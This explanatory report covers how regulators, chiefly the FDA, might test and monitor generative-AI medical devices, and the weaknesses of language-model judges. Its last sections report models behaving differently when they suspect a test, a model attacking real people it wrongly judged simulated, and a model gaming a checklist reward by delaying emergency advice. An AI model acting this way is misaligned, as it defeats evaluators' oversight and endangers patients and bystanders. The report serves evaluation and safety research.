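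The company's change plan lists what the company may alter, but the supplier may replace the foundation model and may not explain the change. The plan could cover this by requiring the company to run a set of tests before it switches to any new model. That works only if the supplier gives notice and keeps the old model running until the tests are finished. If the new model fails the tests and the supplier retires the old one, the company has no earlier version to return to, whereas the maker of the lung model can keep selling the version it has. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate fixed versions and advance notice with their suppliers.

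### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA addressed many of these problems on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. According to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The agency's stated reason for looking beyond the usual tests is that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

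The paper rates each device function on two axes. The first is how independently the device acts, with four levels: information that does not direct the user, information that does, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the paper's examples of the first two levels, a score for the risk of a future heart problem and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. The second axis is how serious the harm could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat therefore ranks lower on this axis than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the device acts equally independently in both cases.

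The heart assistant is low on both axes when it explains what a pill is for, but telling a patient whether chest pain needs emergency care directs action, and a mistake could be fatal. One conversation can move from one to the other, so the FDA is considering how to assess risk over realistic conversations. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. The agency would also count both missed emergencies and needless referrals, so an assistant could not pass by sending everyone to hospital.

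The FDA bases its approach to testing before approval on how doctors qualify. Benchmarking, the counterpart of an exam, would cover up to ten elements, such as recognising an emergency, staying within scope, calculating doses and giving consistent answers to reworded questions. Clinical confirmation, the counterpart of supervised practice, could use past patient inputs, a silent trial, actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases or a prospective study. The tests would apply to the finished product, not to the foundation model alone. For the heart assistant, actors have an advantage over recorded conversations because they can respond to what it writes.

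A public benchmark is a less reliable test if the model was trained on its questions and answers, and the heart company cannot be sure that this didn't happen, because its supplier did the training. The lung maker trained its own model, so it knows that its 10,000 test scans played no part in training. The FDA asks whether outside bodies could keep hidden test sets, according to WSGR, a law firm. The FDA also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily give it a master file of confidential information about their models. The file could state where the training data came from and include a commitment to give notice of updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any use, so the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

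After release, the maker would rerun the benchmark on a schedule and whenever something important changed, such as the supplier's model. Independent clinicians would review samples of real inputs and outputs, and statistical checks would test for drift. A change plan could let the maker release some modifications without a new application if they passed the rerun.

The most consequential idea in the paper may be "to accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring, which the FDA is considering, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). In April, the agency had cited the limits of monitoring when it refused to exempt radiology software from review.

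Those limits are, if anything, worse for free text, because someone has to read it. Suppose the heart assistant sends 50,000 replies a month and one in 500, or about 100 a month, leaves out an emergency instruction the patient needed. Clinicians who read a random 200 replies a month would come across one such omission every two and a half months on average. Reading more replies about chest pain would help, but the trade still seems easier to defend for an assistant that explains what medicines are for.

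### Objections and the British approach

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, care providers and device companies among the commenters.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models, supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs. It objects to using them as a new system of legal classes, and warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the risk. It also wants clear criteria for where a device belongs, because two companies could describe similar products differently. It disputes that a product is riskier just because patients use it. The FDA is concerned about patient use because patients often cannot tell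 when an answer is wrong. That reason seems good for the heart assistant, since no professional reads the reply before the patient acts on it.

The Chamber has a stronger argument when it asks the FDA to test specific tasks instead of general "competency". A doctor who passes a hard exam can usually manage the easier parts of the job, but a language model may answer exam questions well and still fail to advise calling an ambulance in an emergency.

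Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, makes the more basic objection that acceptance criteria should follow from a product's design requirements, and the paper does not discuss how to write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. This seems right, because someone has to decide which replies must mention emergency care before anyone can count the heart assistant's omissions. Lenz also doubts that the trade will happen, because earlier FDA guidance already allowed evidence from after release to settle some questions about effectiveness, and the agency has been reluctant to use that option.

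Innolitics, which helps companies obtain clearance, supports trading study before release for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release tests one version at one moment and can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. Both points are fair, but monitoring catches failures only after they have affected patients.

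Britain's plan to start new models under close supervision also relies on evidence from use. US and British regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. A supervised start would suit the heart assistant in one respect, because real patients would decide what to type. But if a clinician had to read every reply before the patient did, the assistant would save little work, which would create pressure to end supervision early.

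### Language models as judges

Clinicians cannot read everything that generative products write. One company's system drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention*. Developers therefore use a second language model, called a judge, to grade the first model's text against written criteria.

Judges are weakest at detecting omissions. The 2026 perspective describes an AI scribe, a program that drafts the record of a visit, that left out the doctor's instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returned. In a comparison of eight judge designs, the judges told an intact note from one with a fact removed little better than chance, although they were good at spotting added or altered facts. Telling them to check for completeness did not help. Detection of omissions partly recovered only when the judge checked each fact in the transcript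 against the note.

High agreement with doctors can hide a judge's failure to catch unsafe notes. If doctors rate 5 of 100 notes unsafe and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with the doctors on 95% of the notes but misses all 5 unsafe ones. In an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's medicine, judges instructed to pass or fail each answer passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

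Such a judge can make a non-inferiority test nearly useless. Suppose the judge passes every safe reply and 89% of unsafe ones. If an update cuts the share of safe replies from 95% to 85%, the share the judge passes falls only from 99.5% to 98.4%. The update would meet a 2-point margin despite tripling the number of unsafe replies.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 20% of omissions independently, all three will miss the same one 0.8% of the time. If their mistakes overlap, the figure could be as high as 20%. In the children's medicine evaluation, the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians, and panels of several models did no better than the best single judge. Under the FDA's paper, a language model that grades a device would have to be independent, as a human expert must be. Innolitics reads this as independence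 from both the device maker and the model's developer. That removes a conflict of interest, but models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

A judge can also drift, because its supplier may update the model behind it. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If the heart assistant's average score rises from 90 to 94 after an update to the judge, the company can have the new judge regrade the old replies. If they also score 94, the judge has changed and the assistant probably hasn't. Regrading old replies cannot show whether the judge works on new kinds of question, so clinicians also need to review recent replies. When the assistant and the judge use the same supplier's model, one update can change both.

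The risk grows when a company uses the scores to choose its next version. A team that tries 50 sets of instructions and keeps the one with the highest score will favour faults the judge overlooks. The same problem occurs in training. In a study of simulated medical consultations, a model that earned points for each item on a list learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and recover the lost points by adding other advice. On physicians' criteria not used in training, its replies were less appropriate than the untrained model's. In another study, instructions reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge and 13.1 according to another, but they also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

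The perspective therefore recommends that a judge used to help select an update should not be the only source of evidence for it. The new version should be compared with the one it would replace on hidden cases not used in development. The assessors should have had no role in building the judge or choosing the update, and should not know which version wrote each reply or how the judge scored it. The company should set its acceptance criteria beforehand and report harms separately. For broad, risky changes that are hard to reverse, the perspective recommends a prospective study in the setting where people will use the product.

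For a product like the heart assistant, a single offline comparison seems feasible, but clinicians would have to repeat it for every update. Suppose both versions leave out a needed emergency instruction in 2% of replies, and the company wants to rule out a rise of more than 2 percentage points. With a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of success, clinicians would have to read about 600 replies from each version. Reusing the same cases for later updates would bring back the problem of overfitting to the test set.

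Neither the FDA's guidance on change plans nor its discussion paper specifies what evidence such an update needs. The perspective proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation under the plan's modification protocol. It acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether its requirements are feasible, and that some of its claims rest mainly on preprints.

### Models that recognise a test

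All the tests so far assume that a model responds to a test case as it would to the same case in real use. A language model may not, because the wording or setting can reveal that the case is a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discusses this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It ran a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 through an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation. The figure comes from a single pre-release test, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技.

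The finding does not mean that the model misbehaves in 96% of real cases, or even that it behaved differently in the test. Considering a possibility is not the same as believing it, and a model might also wonder about tests during ordinary use. Suppose that a model treats a share a_test of test cases and a share a_use of real cases as tests. Its error rate is e_T when it does so and e_N when it does not. If the cases are otherwise alike, then

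error in use − error in test = (a_test − a_use) × (e_N − e_T)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model suspects a test in 96% of test cases and 10% of real cases, and that its error rate is 1% when it suspects a test and 5% when it does not. Its error rate would be about 1.2% in testing and 4.6% in real use, and a larger test would not close the gap. The gap would be zero if the model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, or if it suspected a test equally often in testing and real use. The AISI's figure is evidence only about a_test, the share of test cases that the model treats as tests.

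Other evidence suggests that models can behave differently when they believe they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a sibling of Mythos 5.2, a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced the share only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. Similarly, Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour in other models increased when researchers suppressed awareness of the test and decreased when they induced it.

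*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit found signs in 43% of transcripts that Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The company published little or nothing about whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. A language-model judge scored the transcripts, so the figure depends on that judge's accuracy.

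Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unrelated to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to think nothing was real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the model might act differently when it doesn't suspect one.

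None of these experiments involved a medical device, so they do not show that the heart assistant would answer exam questions more carefully than patients' messages. The company could check by giving the assistant the same questions in an exam style, such as "A 58-year-old man presents with recurrent chest pain", and in a patient's style, such as "chest feels funny again". AISI has built a tool that makes its own evaluations look more like real deployment. A silent trial would be more realistic because the messages would come from real patients, but it could test only the first reply in each conversation because patients would not see that reply and could not respond to it.
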